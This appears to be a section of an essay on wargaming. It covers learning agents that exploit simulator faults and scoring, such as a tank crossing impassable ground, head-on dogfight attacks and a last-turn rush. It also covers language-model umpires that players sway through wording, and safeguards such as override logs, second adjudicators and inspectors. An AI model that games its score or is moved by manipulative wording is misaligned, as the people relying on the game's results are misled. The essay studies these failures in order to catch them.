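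The OpSim agent fought 212,000 battles in 44 hours. The mission takes eight hours in real time, so if every battle ran its full length, the agent had the equivalent of about 190 years of continuous practice. It lost 0.4 Blue units per battle and destroyed 8.4 Red ones, while a commander following rules written by military experts lost about four and destroyed 5.4. The agent attacked only with its tanks and armoured infantry vehicles and kept weaker units out of the fight.

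That may be sound tactics, but all these numbers are adjudicated values. In a real battle, weaker units may do things that the simulator leaves out, such as holding ground after the tanks have moved on. If so, part of the agent's advantage would come from the simulator's error. Goecks and colleagues conclude that learning agents can help people detect faults in simulators. That use is better supported than the tactics, because a tank crossing impassable ground proves that the simulator has a fault.

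The researchers also worried that agents would sacrifice units whenever this raised the final score, as in the last-turn rush, which scored 23 while the sound plan scored 18. They penalised losses but found it hard to balance the penalty against the other goals. They also describe a study by Boron and Darken in which agents followed different principles of war depending on the discount factor, a setting that determines how much less a future reward counts than an immediate one.

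Another approach limits what the agent controls. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, Black (2024) combined a learning agent that made the high-level decisions with scripted units that handled the details, and reported better performance. A tank whose script keeps it to the proper crossings can't discover a gap in the terrain. But the agent giving it objectives could still exploit the scoring, and the script could contain errors. Black also tried learning at every level of command, which didn't improve performance in the first tests.

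### Head-on in the AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held a competition between computer pilots in simulated F-16 fighters. An agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat agents from seven other companies and then won all five fights against an experienced Air Force pilot, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

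In its first three rounds against other agents, the agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired as it flew at it head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Training rules normally forbid Air Force and Navy pilots to face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other.

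The simulated gun made such attacks attractive. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, whose agent came second, give the formula. An aircraft does damage whenever its opponent is between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second is

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

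This value rises from zero at 3,000 feet to one half at 1,750 and one at 500. The damage stops at distances under 500 feet. The agents didn't fire individual rounds, so only aiming mattered.

Two aircraft flying at each other at 750 feet per second each close from 3,000 feet apart to 500 in about 1.7 seconds. An aircraft that aims perfectly throughout does as much damage as it would in 0.83 seconds at the maximum rate. A pursuer holding steady 1,750 feet behind its opponent would do the same damage in the same 1.7 seconds, but it would first have to get into that position, which is the hard part of a dogfight and is unnecessary in a head-on attack.

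The opponent can shoot back during those 1.7 seconds, so the agent with the better aim wins. The cone is about 105 feet wide at a range of 3,000 feet but only 17 feet wide at 500. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, which a real pilot has to judge by eye and instruments. It also accepted new control inputs 50 times a second. The agents may not have been penalized for colliding. Pope and colleagues write that a fight ends when an aircraft runs out of health or drops below 1,000 feet, or when 300 seconds have passed, but they don't mention collisions.

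The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes Colonel Dan Javorsek, DARPA's manager for the programme, as saying that the agent could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered.

There is a good argument on the other side. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* points out that the ban on head-on attacks is a training regulation and doesn't apply in combat. The ban protects pilots who are supposed to land safely afterwards. The human in the final may therefore have been the one following an unrealistic rule. An aircraft without a pilot could also accept a greater risk of collision, so it might realistically fly more boldly than a human would.

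The head-on attack also doesn't explain the whole result. In the fifth fight the human pilot switched to hard turns to keep his distance, but the agent got behind him and won. It could evidently fly a conventional dogfight, though still with perfect information. Pope and colleagues report that their agent, which finished second to Heron's, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none. Both agents may have been very good, or the simulator may have favoured any agent over any human.

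Adding sensor errors, limited ammunition and a penalty for collisions would help distinguish between these explanations. DARPA's wider programme later moved on to full-scale aircraft in live flight, where an agent can't rely on perfect data. The simulated fights are good evidence that an agent could control an F-16 model very precisely, but weak evidence that head-on gun attacks would work in war.

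### Where the comparison with human players fails

The terrain fault resembles the human exploits in NAVTAG and the Swedish cadets' game, but unlike those players, the agent had no way to tell that anything was wrong. An officer who saw a tank cross an impassable river bed would know, whether or not he took advantage of it, because he has read the rules and knows what tanks are. The designers had marked the ground as impassable on their map, but the agent learned the rules only from the code, which let the tank cross.

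Human players also bring expectations from outside the game, whereas a learning agent has only what it gets from its score and its training. Most of the *Traveller* entrants built fleets that resembled real navies, although no rule required it, and jeered at one that didn't. Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense helped it, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like.

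Training can still lead an agent to respect some implied rules that nobody wrote down. AlphaStar, which reached the highest competitive level at *StarCraft II*, learned partly from hundreds of thousands of games by expert players and probably picked up some of their habits along with their skill. Pope and colleagues built expert knowledge into the rewards for their dogfighting agent. But if breaking an implied rule raises the score, further training will tend to remove the habit of following it.

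People don't always respect the implied rules they know. Frank's cadets understood what their units represented and still slipped into gamer mode. An agent trained only on a score lacks even that unreliable restraint, because it never knew the implied rules.

The types of player don't transfer well to learning agents either. Calling an agent unsportsmanlike makes little sense if it has no idea what its opponent expects, though the person who enters it in a contest does know. Lenat knew that his fleet exploited unrealistic rules, and he wrote that his goal was to win the tournament, not to advance real warfare. That was a fair aim in a hobby tournament, but an analyst has much less excuse for presenting an agent's exploit as a finding about war.

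Another difference is that a human player can explain his moves. The NAVTAG officer could have explained his trick in a sentence. The agents in the Army and DARPA experiments were neural networks, which store what they have learned as large sets of numbers and can't give reasons. Goecks and colleagues had to look for unintended behaviour by visualising the battles, and wanted better tools for doing so. Language models can explain a move in words, although the explanation may not give the real reason.

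EURISKO was unusual because it stored its rules in a readable form, with a record of what had created each one, but the recorded reason could be wrong. After many simulated defeats, EURISKO lowered its rating of energy weapons and inferred that a weapon that can't hit at long range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat considered this good advice but noted that the weapons were losing mainly because they couldn't get through heavy armour, not because of their range. Human explanations can be wrong in similar ways, and a player with a reputation to protect may also have a reason to mislead.

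Agents are much easier to retest than people. Nobody could return the Blue fleet to its starting position and have Van Riper attack a hundred more times with no memory of the first battle. With an agent, researchers can close the gap in the terrain, train a new agent from scratch and measure how much the score drops. They would still have to check how the new agent wins, because it may have found a different exploit, as EURISKO did in 1982.

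## When a language model plays or judges

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text using patterns it learned from a huge amount of writing. It can therefore rule on moves that no designer listed in advance, which used to require a human umpire. It can also play one side or all of them. A learning agent can exploit only what the simulator's code allows, but when a language model is the umpire, a player can also try to influence the ruling through the wording of an order.

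### An umpire that writes the story

One of the earliest systems built for this was Snow Globe, from IQT Labs, part of a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. Hogan and Brennen (2024) describe it in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. A program called the control keeps a running text record of the game (the "history"). On each move it sends every player the history, a description of that player's role (a "persona") and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" A player may be a language model or a person typing into a web page.

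The players write their plans without seeing each other's. A language model then receives the history and the plans, with an instruction to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the next month. That narrative becomes part of the history from which the next move starts. The designers also wanted events that no leader had ordered, such as riots, so they added "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction.

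Their example is a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, over a province that has declared independence. In one published move, both leaders proposed talks. The umpire's narrative added that several of the province's leaders had defected to Azuristan, which neither player had planned. The narrative included no odds for this event. A human umpire might have invented it too, but could at least have said how likely it was.

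Snow Globe uses no dice, but its software picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the same plans lead to a different story each time. The most common faults are outcomes that repeat from move to move and plans that the umpire makes up for the players. Hogan and Brennen still consider some invention essential, because an open-ended game needs events that nobody scripted in advance.

The original project, IQT Labs' *Snow Globe*, has ended, and its code repository has been archived and read-only since 18 March 2026. Anyone can still copy the code, and a package called *Ice Orb* offers nearly the same features.

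### Adding dice or a combat model

An umpire can also estimate the odds and roll a die to decide the outcome. Human umpires sometimes have to press players for an estimate first, and *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* suggests asking a player who calls something "impossible" what percentage chance it has.

The AI umpires that Epstein tested worked this way, in an exercise by the Long Game Project, a consultancy that Epstein founded. Each player's action comes with a claimed chance of success and a list of reasons for and against. The rulebook turns a claimed chance of *p*% into a target for a 20-sided die:

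target = (100 − *p*) / 5 + 1

A claim of 60% gives a target of 9. The rules also raise the roll by up to three points if there are more reasons for than against, or lower it by up to three if there are fewer. In one case the die showed 10 and the rules added 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling on the same action without the rulebook, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

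For each ruling, the model received the scenario, the action and the reasons for it, each side's resources, and its own earlier rulings. A human umpire would normally know much more about the state of the game.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) gives the language model a smaller role in its GenWar system. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes connecting a model to AFSIM, a simulation that the US military commonly uses to calculate how weapons and vehicles perform. The first test had two Blue players and one Red, and a person or a language model could fill any seat. A player describes a move in ordinary English, the model translates it into AFSIM's inputs, and AFSIM calculates the result.

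According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), setting up an AFSIM scenario by hand often takes a team of specialists a month or more. AFSIM rejects impossible inputs, so the model can't, for example, land aircraft on the moon.

AFSIM can't reject an order that is physically possible but isn't what the player intended. If a commander wants a carrier kept "well back" and the model enters 100 kilometres when the commander meant 400, AFSIM will accept the figure. The people GenWar is meant to help may not be able to spot the error. Kelly Diaz, who manages the programme, said of AFSIM after a week's training, "I still can't do anything in it." Any faults in AFSIM itself also remain.

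| System | The language model's job | What settles the outcome | Where an error can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow Globe | Write what happened | The language model | Anywhere in the story |
| Long Game Project exercise | Set or adjust the odds | A 20-sided die | The odds |
| GenWar | Translate orders | AFSIM | The translation, or AFSIM |

APL also built SAGE, in which language models can fill every role, including the umpire's. Breaking Defense reports that James Miller, an assistant director at APL, admitted at a wargaming conference that SAGE "loves to go off the rails" without people. In October 2025, Johns Hopkins APL (2025) announced a GenWar Lab with two main tools: GenWar Sim, which runs on AFSIM, and GenWar TTX, which provides AI advisers and enemy leaders for tabletop exercises, much as SAGE did. The lab expected to open a dedicated building in 2026. AFCEA reports that the lab is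 already delivering to users and that GenWar Sim can return a result in about a minute.

### Winning by wording

Almost nobody has measured how model umpires perform in military wargames. The U.S. Naval War College (2026) hosted the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming only in September of that year. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *Call of Cthulhu*, a horror role-playing game in which the game master decides whether a risky action needs a dice roll.

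Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, had 22 language models make that decision. Three of the models also wrote the 5,376 test cases, which experienced players checked. Each case stated the facts of the situation, then described the player's action in one of four wordings. The table shows how often the models let an action succeed without a roll when the rules required one.

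| Wording | Example | Average of 22 models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "I try to climb the wall" | 3.6% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Risk left out | "I quickly hop over the wall and succeed" | 6.8% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Claimed expertise | "As an expert, I easily scale the surface" | 9.6% | 19.0% | 0.9% |
| Spurious reasoning | "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty" | 17.1% | 43.1% | 9.4% |

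Nearly all the errors helped the player. The umpires demanded an unnecessary roll in fewer than one case in a thousand.

These errors compound over a game. Suppose a plan needs three actions in a row, each with a 60% chance on the dice. The plan has a 22% chance of success if the umpire never waives a roll. With GPT-5.4's rates, and assuming each ruling is independent, the same plan has a 25% chance if the player words the actions plainly and a 46% chance if the player adds spurious reasons.

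GPT-5.4 was easier to persuade than the older GPT-5, although the newer GPT-5.5 was harder to persuade than both. Claude's persuasive statements were about twice as long as Gemini's, but Gemini's fooled the umpires more often. That comparison is rough because each model also wrote its own scenarios, and Gemini's scenarios seem to have been harder.

Chen and colleagues' results on climbing walls may not apply to commanding brigades. The study tested one yes-or-no decision at a time and did not measure how often human game masters would give way to the same wording. In many wargames, players are also supposed to argue for their moves, and a good reason should improve the odds. "The convoy always uses the same road" is a good reason to expect an ambush to work if the scenario includes that fact, and the umpire has to notice when it doesn't.

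In the Long Game Project exercise, a player could lower the target without even making an argument, because the rulebook starts from the player's own estimate of the odds. Claiming an 80% chance where 60% would be honest lowers the target from 9 to 5. The players followed a fixed script, so nobody tried this. But when Gemini could adjust the rulebook's target, the correlation between the claimed odds and its final target was −0.93, where −1 would mean the claim determined the target completely. When Gemini set the target without the rulebook, the correlation was −0.31. The rulebook made Gemini's rulings more consistent, but it would also have made exaggeration more effective. Epstein notes that ordinary rigid tables don't depend on what the player claims, so this weakness comes from the exercise's particular rules.

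Research on model judges outside games has found cruder failures. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested models that mark answers to questions as right or wrong. When the "answer" was only a punctuation mark, such as a colon, GPT-4o marked it correct up to 35% of the time. Judges that the researchers had trained to resist such tricks almost never made this mistake. GPT-4o is now an old model, and marking answers is a different task from judging a battle, so the figure doesn't predict how often an umpire would reward an empty order.

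### Model players and human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), the largest comparison with experts, is already dated. It gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate teams facing the same crisis. The experts' and models' responses were broadly similar but differed significantly in particular actions and strategic tendencies. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, though real people with such different dispositions would probably act differently.

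Snow Globe's designers did find an effect of personality. They gave each leader either a "dove" persona, which was to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk" persona, which would start one if necessary, and ran each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one game between two doves, four between a dove and a hawk, and 14 between two hawks. The gap between the first two pairings is small enough that it would appear about one time in three even if both were equally prone to war, but the result for two hawks is clearly different. Hogan and Brennen point out that the earlier study made its models choose from prewritten options, while their own models could do anything, but nobody has shown that this explains why the two studies' results differ.

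The same uncertainty affects a dispute over whether language models resort to nuclear weapons. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They expected escalation because Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulations. In the first game, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one country, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still found a way to end the crisis. Nuclear strikes occurred only in the third game, when Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

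Other researchers attribute escalation to the models' training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the game's objectives instead, but they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It set no goals at first, and it let players write their own moves. They say they don't know which change mattered.

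The choice of model can also matter. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) found that Mistral 7B, a small model, often favoured negotiation even when its persona called for something else, and that GPT-3.5 did this less. They also describe an April 2025 game in which six people worked with AI assistants on an invented crisis. The reported averages suggest that only four of the six answered the survey afterwards. All who answered agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but only one player had asked an assistant for its sources.

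More direct evidence may come soon. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a planned contest between US service members and an AI adversary, with drone swarms and carrier groups. Even good results would show how well an AI plays, not whether it plays like a particular foreign commander. An essay in War on the Rocks argues similarly that nuclear games reveal a good deal about language models and little about a conflict that humans control.

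### Running the game again

A sponsor who dislikes a human umpire's ruling has to overrule the umpire, but with a model umpire the sponsor can run the game again. If Blue's plan succeeds in 30% of runs, a sponsor who runs the game five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one success, and ten runs raise that to 97%. The successful run is a real output of the system, and nobody had to alter a loss figure or refloat a ship to get it.

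Epstein's experiment shows that rerunning a game can change both individual rulings and the game's conclusions. In the exercise, AI agents had broken into a company's servers, and one finding was that the next generation of agents resumed their work. This happened in six of nine games under the rulebook. When Gemini adjusted the rulebook's targets in two runs with the same actions and die rolls, it happened in eight games in the first run and six in the second. With a panel of four models, it happened in all nine.

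That finding depended on only 15 of the 378 rulings. Another finding, that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every umpire's first run, and only one repeat run lowered the count, to eight. A sponsor who wanted a different answer would therefore have the best chance of getting one when the conclusion depends on a few close rulings.

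The change may not show up in the overall success rate. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, leaving only eight more successes. The models' reported confidence wouldn't have helped much either, since it never fell below 0.56 out of 1 across 1,511 rulings by panel members. Disagreement within the panel also didn't predict which outcomes would change.

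Rewording the instructions gives a sponsor even more control. Two sets of 20 Snow Globe games differed by one sentence in each leader's persona, and one set had one war while the other had 14. In League and Dawson's game, the only nuclear strikes came after Red received a new objective. A sponsor who wanted a smoother campaign could delete "Include unexpected consequences" from the umpire's instructions.

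Such edits are usually innocent, because designers have to adjust a prompt until the output makes sense. But if the staff rewrite the prompt only when Blue loses strangely, the game will gradually come to favour Blue, as it does when they correct a combat model only after Blue complains.

There is no known documented case of a sponsor doing either of these things in a wargame. That is only mildly reassuring, because such cases would be hard to discover. We know what happened in the Midway and Millennium Challenge games largely because an umpire and a Red commander remembered it and wrote it down. If language models fill those roles and someone deletes the run, there is no participant who remembers it and could complain to a newspaper.

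### The case for repeated games

The best reason to use a language model is also that it can play a game many times. If a plan fails in one game out of five, there is an 80% chance that a single game won't reveal the problem, but only about a 1% chance that none of 20 games will. Millennium Challenge, despite its cost, produced one attack on one fleet. Snow Globe can play through a short tabletop exercise in less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a small group of people would need 20 minutes or more.

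APL talks about running hundreds of games in a few days and having people examine the strange or recurring results. "The goal isn't to find 'the answer,'" Andrew Mara, its head of national security analysis, told Breaking Defense. This is a sensible use because a person who reads an absurd result can discard it with little lost.

The spread of outcomes across repeated games describes the model's behaviour, not the real chances of those outcomes in a war. Repetition averages out luck but does not remove a bias that all the runs share. For example, a thousand games between players who lean towards negotiation will consistently end peacefully.

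The other advantage is that a computer can keep every prompt, ruling and stated reason, whereas a human umpire's reasoning is mostly lost by the end of the day. These records let Epstein return to the same 378 actions with different umpires. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a study of written strategies for sharing or keeping a prize, did something similar outside wargaming. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each strategy implied, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 then ruled on the same set. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative Wargaming* also advertises adjudication that users can trace, although they can trace AFSIM's calculation more reliably than why the language model translated an order as it did.

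A stored prompt may not be enough to reproduce a ruling. Companies update their models, sometimes under the same name, and Epstein did not record the exact versions or randomness settings, so an exact repeat may already be impossible. The record also covers only the runs that somebody kept. If a sponsor deletes nine games and files the tenth, the record of that game can be complete and accurate without showing an auditor that the other nine were played.

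## Safeguards against exploitation and override

The easiest safeguards against exploits and overrides make people commit themselves before they know which side will benefit. For example, agreeing beforehand how many games will count takes almost no effort and makes it harder for a sponsor to delete nine games and file the tenth. More demanding safeguards need extra staff, extra games or outsiders with the power to inspect the records.

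### Before play

As a first step, designers can list the goals they have left unstated, ask why nobody wrote them down and check that the players understand them, as Weuve and colleagues suggest. One more sentence in his orders might have stopped the player who won by starting a global war. Designers can find such gaps in an hour or two by asking each player, before the game, to describe a victory that would horrify the sponsor. This exercise won't reveal faults in the software, and every goal that designers turn into points gives players something new to exploit.

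Testers should also try to break the game. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a meeting of 17 experienced wargamers, about half of whom worked out how to design a game that would deceive the officials relying on it. The group recommends play tests that expose a design's weak points so that the staff can fix them. It would also let the sponsor play Red, but not play Blue or adjudicate. A sponsor who plays Red has a reason to look for flaws in the concept. The testers should preferably not play in the real game, since people who know a game well seem more inclined to exploit it.

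Staff can also test the parts of a model separately. Burns and colleagues describe how the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory prepared a game called *Ender's Shadow*. Its staff repeatedly simulated everything from a naval strike missile to row boats, using random draws, to make sure each behaved according to its specifications. Such tests could have caught the outdated night-time figure for Blue's aircraft. They would probably have missed the fault that kept Blue's ships from shooting down air-launched missiles in 2002, because it lay in the connections between programs.

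A learning agent can try far more plans than a hostile team, so it can find rare faults that the team would miss. Walsh and colleagues, cited by Goecks and colleagues, compared ten games with ten military command processes and concluded that AI agents regularly exploit fixed, well-defined rules. This tendency is a drawback in an agent meant to give military advice, but it is useful for testing rules.

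Most of the effort goes into the software. Goecks and colleagues needed a simulator with realistic terrain and weapons that another program could control, and that could run faster than real time in many copies at once. They couldn't find one that met all these requirements, so they had to adapt existing software. An agent also can't search a game in which a human umpire rules on every move.

The last step before play is to agree on the grounds for an override. A short list might allow the controllers to stop a physical impossibility, correct a specific fault or restore forces so that training can continue. It should state who can invoke each ground and what happens to the original result. Downes-Martin and colleagues also propose that an independent board approve or reject the game's assumptions. In Unified Vision, such a board would have had to decide before play whether Blue could destroy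 missiles it hadn't found. The safeguard fails if the list includes a ground as broad as "unrealistic play", which can cover almost any result the controllers dislike.

### During play

Rubel's essay in *Wargame Pathologies* proposes that the game director require umpires to log the major assumptions behind their rulings. Analysts can then work backwards from an outcome to decide whether it supports a conclusion. The same log can record overrides. An entry for the ambushed fuel convoy might look like this.

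| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Day 1, second move |
| Result under the rules | Red destroys the convoy and Blue's tanks stop |
| Change | Control returns all the fuel |
| Agreed ground | Training: 40 officers still have four days to practise |
| Fault found in the ambush | None |
| Decision by | Game director |
| Later results that depend on the change | Every Blue advance from the third move onwards |

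The last line is probably the most useful. Without it, a reader who finds a successful Blue attack on the fourth day cannot easily connect that success with fuel that Blue should not have had.

Logging everything by hand is impractical in a large game. According to Burns and colleagues, players in the Naval War College's Global 14B game submitted an average of 683 orders per move. In a typical game with two moves a day, adjudicators have about two hours per move, which would leave ten or eleven seconds for each order. Spending one minute writing an explanation for each order would take more than 11 hours of staff time. Software should therefore store every order and result, and umpires should write down reasons only when they depart from the rules or make an assumption that affects several rulings.

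A slower game allows fuller records. The Navy Warfare Development Command runs games by email. Players have two weeks to prepare each move and the staff have two weeks to adjudicate it, so a two-move game takes about eight weeks. A lead adjudicator checks that the staff can explain each decision.

A log also misses anything people don't record, such as a telephone call telling Red not to attack. Downes-Martin and colleagues suggest putting observers from outside organisations in each team and keeping the data in an independent archive that records every change. If the software sent each run to the archive automatically, a sponsor could no longer delete runs unnoticed.

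When the controllers restore forces, they can treat the unwelcome result as the end of one run and start a second. In 2002 the first run would have ended on 27 July with the attack on Blue's fleet. The second would have begun with the fleet restored, and the Marines could still have landed. Restarting is much easier in software. STORM, a US campaign simulation that analysts have adapted for wargames, normally has a checkpoint every 12 simulated hours and can restart between turns.

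Both sides know about the ambush in the second run, so it is not a fair repeat of the first. Blue will guard its next convoy, and Red has lost the advantage of surprise. A fresh team would solve this, but the organizers would have to find one. In a student game at the Naval Postgraduate School, two Blue teams played at the same time, one with a proposed undersea system and one without it, so the students could compare results. Two runs still show very little about how often a plan works. The U.S. Naval War College's *U.S. Naval Forces Europe & Africa Launches Euro-Atlantic War Game 2026* describes a better design for that purpose, which compares several dozen runs.

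Rubel also proposes letting games that fall behind schedule end early because, he writes, "garbage on schedule is still garbage." An organisation could plan a series in which some games stop before covering all their objectives and later games continue from there. Alternatively, it could spread its objectives over a year's games, so that no single game has to meet them all.

Follow-on games would prevent many of the time jumps that decide events without playing them, but they need spare capacity. According to *Defense Analysis* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office's review of military wargaming, the Naval War College can meet only about 40% of the demand for its games, so each follow-on game would displace someone else's. A sponsor may also lose interest after a bad first result, so the organisers should book the follow-on game before the first one starts.

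### After play

Stephen Downes-Martin estimates that 90% of the data from a game is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone records it immediately. Weuve and colleagues therefore want a rigorous debrief rather than a round of opinions. Collecting the players' reasons after each move, before they learn the outcome and start explaining it, helps. Surveys can collect these reasons, but Burns and colleagues warn that the questions may suggest options the players hadn't considered.

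It is useful to ask a player who has just won how he knew when to act. The NAVTAG officer's honest answer would have been that he went by the length of the turns. Most professional military games promise not to attribute remarks to individuals, which makes this easier to admit, but a player who wants to reuse the trick can still keep quiet. Harper reports that players in the planned Mindgame tournament will have a review tool built on a language model. Such a tool could make a long record quicker to search, but it couldn't recover reasons that players never stated.

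The report should then state, with equal prominence, that Red's ambush stopped Blue on the first morning and that Blue took its objectives in a second run with the fuel restored. Both results must appear in the opening summary, because Downes-Martin and colleagues found that stakeholders rarely read full reports and prefer the quick briefing given straight after play. The group also advises designers to keep play as close as possible to the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the results are easier to accept, without letting those preconceptions drive the game. This advice is hard to follow, and it is poor advice when the main finding is that the sponsor was wrong.

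### An inspector for wargames

Rubel doubts that better design can stop sponsors from controlling results "so long as large dollar procurement programs, organizational power and careers are at stake". He was writing mainly about sponsors who settle everything beforehand and then hold a discussion they call a wargame. He proposes that the Defense Department or, failing that, Congress create a "wargaming inspector general" to observe, criticise and report on major games.

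An inspector who could read the override log and question Red's staff could have examined the 2002 exercise while it was going on. Van Riper's objections would then have reached someone outside the command without a leaked email. But an inspector can attend only a few games, and may not understand a complicated model well enough to find its flaws. Players may also behave differently when an outsider is watching.

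In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that no office was responsible for overseeing all of the US Defense Department's wargames. Officials had identified ten guides to good practice, from which GAO drew 13 common principles. Officials also acknowledged that designers could build a game to reach a predetermined result. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor was using a wargame to promote systems it was selling.

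Some organisations already have partial protection. Staff at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told GAO that they could resist pressure because they were outside their sponsors' chain of command. Federally funded research centres can refuse a game that would compromise their objectivity. Officials thought other wargaming teams inside the department might have less independence. Contractors have a financial reason to please sponsors who might hire them again.

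GAO made ten recommendations, mainly about assessing who runs the games, sharing data and training staff. It did not recommend an inspector or a log of overrides. GAO lists three of the ten as complete, all on education and qualifications. The Navy now has requirements for game directors, developers and analysts, and the Air Force and Space Force have set education standards. The department had provided no update on the other seven by December 2025. Better training should reduce honest mistakes, but it doesn't give a game director more power to refuse a general.

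Proposals for stronger safeguards continue. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued for a central body to counter bad data and institutional bias. *Midway to Milliseconds*, from the US policy group ARI, calls the Defense Department's archive of games "a desert of half-documented exercises". If that is accurate, an inspector working from the archive would often have too little documentation to examine.

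The most useful recent idea may be to change the purpose of some games. In *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs*, Ambler, Nix and Reese (2026) point out that the department has never set a formal process for games that shape future forces, and they propose a sequence of five. In the third, today's forces try to carry out a new concept until they fail, because the failures show what is missing. A sponsor who commissions a game to find failures has much less reason to override them. However, the proposal doesn't include an independent check, so a sponsor could still hide a failure that pointed to a flaw in the concept itself.

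### Checking a learning agent

Humans often catch a fault because it hurts them, as the night-time error hurt Blue's air commanders. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the US Air Force plans to use the same AI tools for Blue and Red. In 2025 the Air Force asked industry for systems whose AI agents could represent "every entity" in a game. If agents on both sides learn to use the same fault, the game may look balanced and nobody will complain.

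Checking therefore has to start with the agent's behaviour. Staff can write a separate program that flags forbidden events, such as a tank on impassable ground, and run it on every battle. They also have to watch some battles themselves, because the program will find only what they thought to forbid. Watching 60 battles chosen at random gives a 95% chance of seeing a trick that the agent uses in one battle in 20, but only a 6% chance of seeing one that it uses in one battle in 1,000. Watching the highest-scoring battles as well improves the odds, since a trick that raises the score a lot should appear in them. If a move looks suspicious, staff can block it and see how much the agent's score falls.

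Some exploits look ordinary on a map. A last-turn rush looks like a bold attack, and the first day's battle gives no sign that it depends on the game ending. A second adjudicator with its own model can expose this by continuing the battle for another day under the same scoring formula.

| Plan | Adjudicator | Objectives held | Force lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-turn rush | First, one day | 3 | 70% | 23 |
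| Last-turn rush | Second, two days | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| Sound plan | First, one day | 2 | 20% | 18 |
| Sound plan | Second, two days | 2 | 25% | 17.5 |

The rush loses 22 points and the sound plan only half a point. Since each score is the plan's true value plus an error, subtracting one score from the other removes the true value:

first score − second score = first error − second error

A large difference therefore means that at least one adjudicator is badly wrong about the plan, but it doesn't show which one. If the second model made Red's counter-attack much too strong, the rush would look worse than it is, so somebody still has to look at the second day and judge whether the counter-attack was plausible.

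The check also helps when a staff picks the best of many plans. If the staff chooses the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans, that plan's score will be too high by an average of 3.2 standard deviations. The second adjudicator's average error for that plan is zero if its errors are independent of the first's, but 1.6 standard deviations if the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both models use the same missile data. If both models share the same faulty code, they will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the fault.

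The second adjudicator loses its value if people use it too often. A staff that trains ten agents and keeps the one that does best under the second adjudicator is also selecting for that model's errors. Preferably, the people training the agent should not have access to the second adjudicator. An agent may also score badly in a new simulator because the controls and displays are unfamiliar, so people should carry out the agent's plan there themselves, or at least test some ordinary plans for comparison.

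Once the staff have repaired a confirmed fault, they should train a new agent from scratch. Continuing to train the old agent is quicker, but that agent may keep habits that were useful only because of the fault. Scores also vary between training runs, so the staff should train several agents with and without the repair before deciding how much the fault affected scores. They then have to check whether the new agents exploit other faults. The OpSim agent took 44 hours to train, so five rounds of repair and retraining, with one agent each, would take about nine days of computing. Finding no faults in the fifth round would be encouraging but would not prove that the model has none left.

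### Repairing away a good tactic

Every repair changes the game and can remove a valid tactic along with the exploit. The umpire at the Midway game may well have thought he was correcting a mistake when he ruled out the position of Red's carriers.

Suppose a surprise attack by a reconnaissance vehicle would put an artillery battalion's guns out of action 30% of the time in reality, but always succeeds in the game. A designer who forbids reconnaissance vehicles from attacking artillery replaces an error of 70 percentage points with one of 30 in the other direction. The new error is smaller but harder to notice, because the raid never happens in play. Giving the battalion a realistic guard would fix the cause and leave the raid available.

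The same applies to scoring. A heavy penalty for losses stops the last-turn rush but can reward inaction, whereas adding a day barely affects the sound plan. In the simulated dogfights, a realistic penalty for collisions would be a better repair than a ban on head-on attacks, because the agent could still learn whether those attacks were worthwhile. Designers can check a repair by first listing some tactics that should still work, then trying them again after the change.

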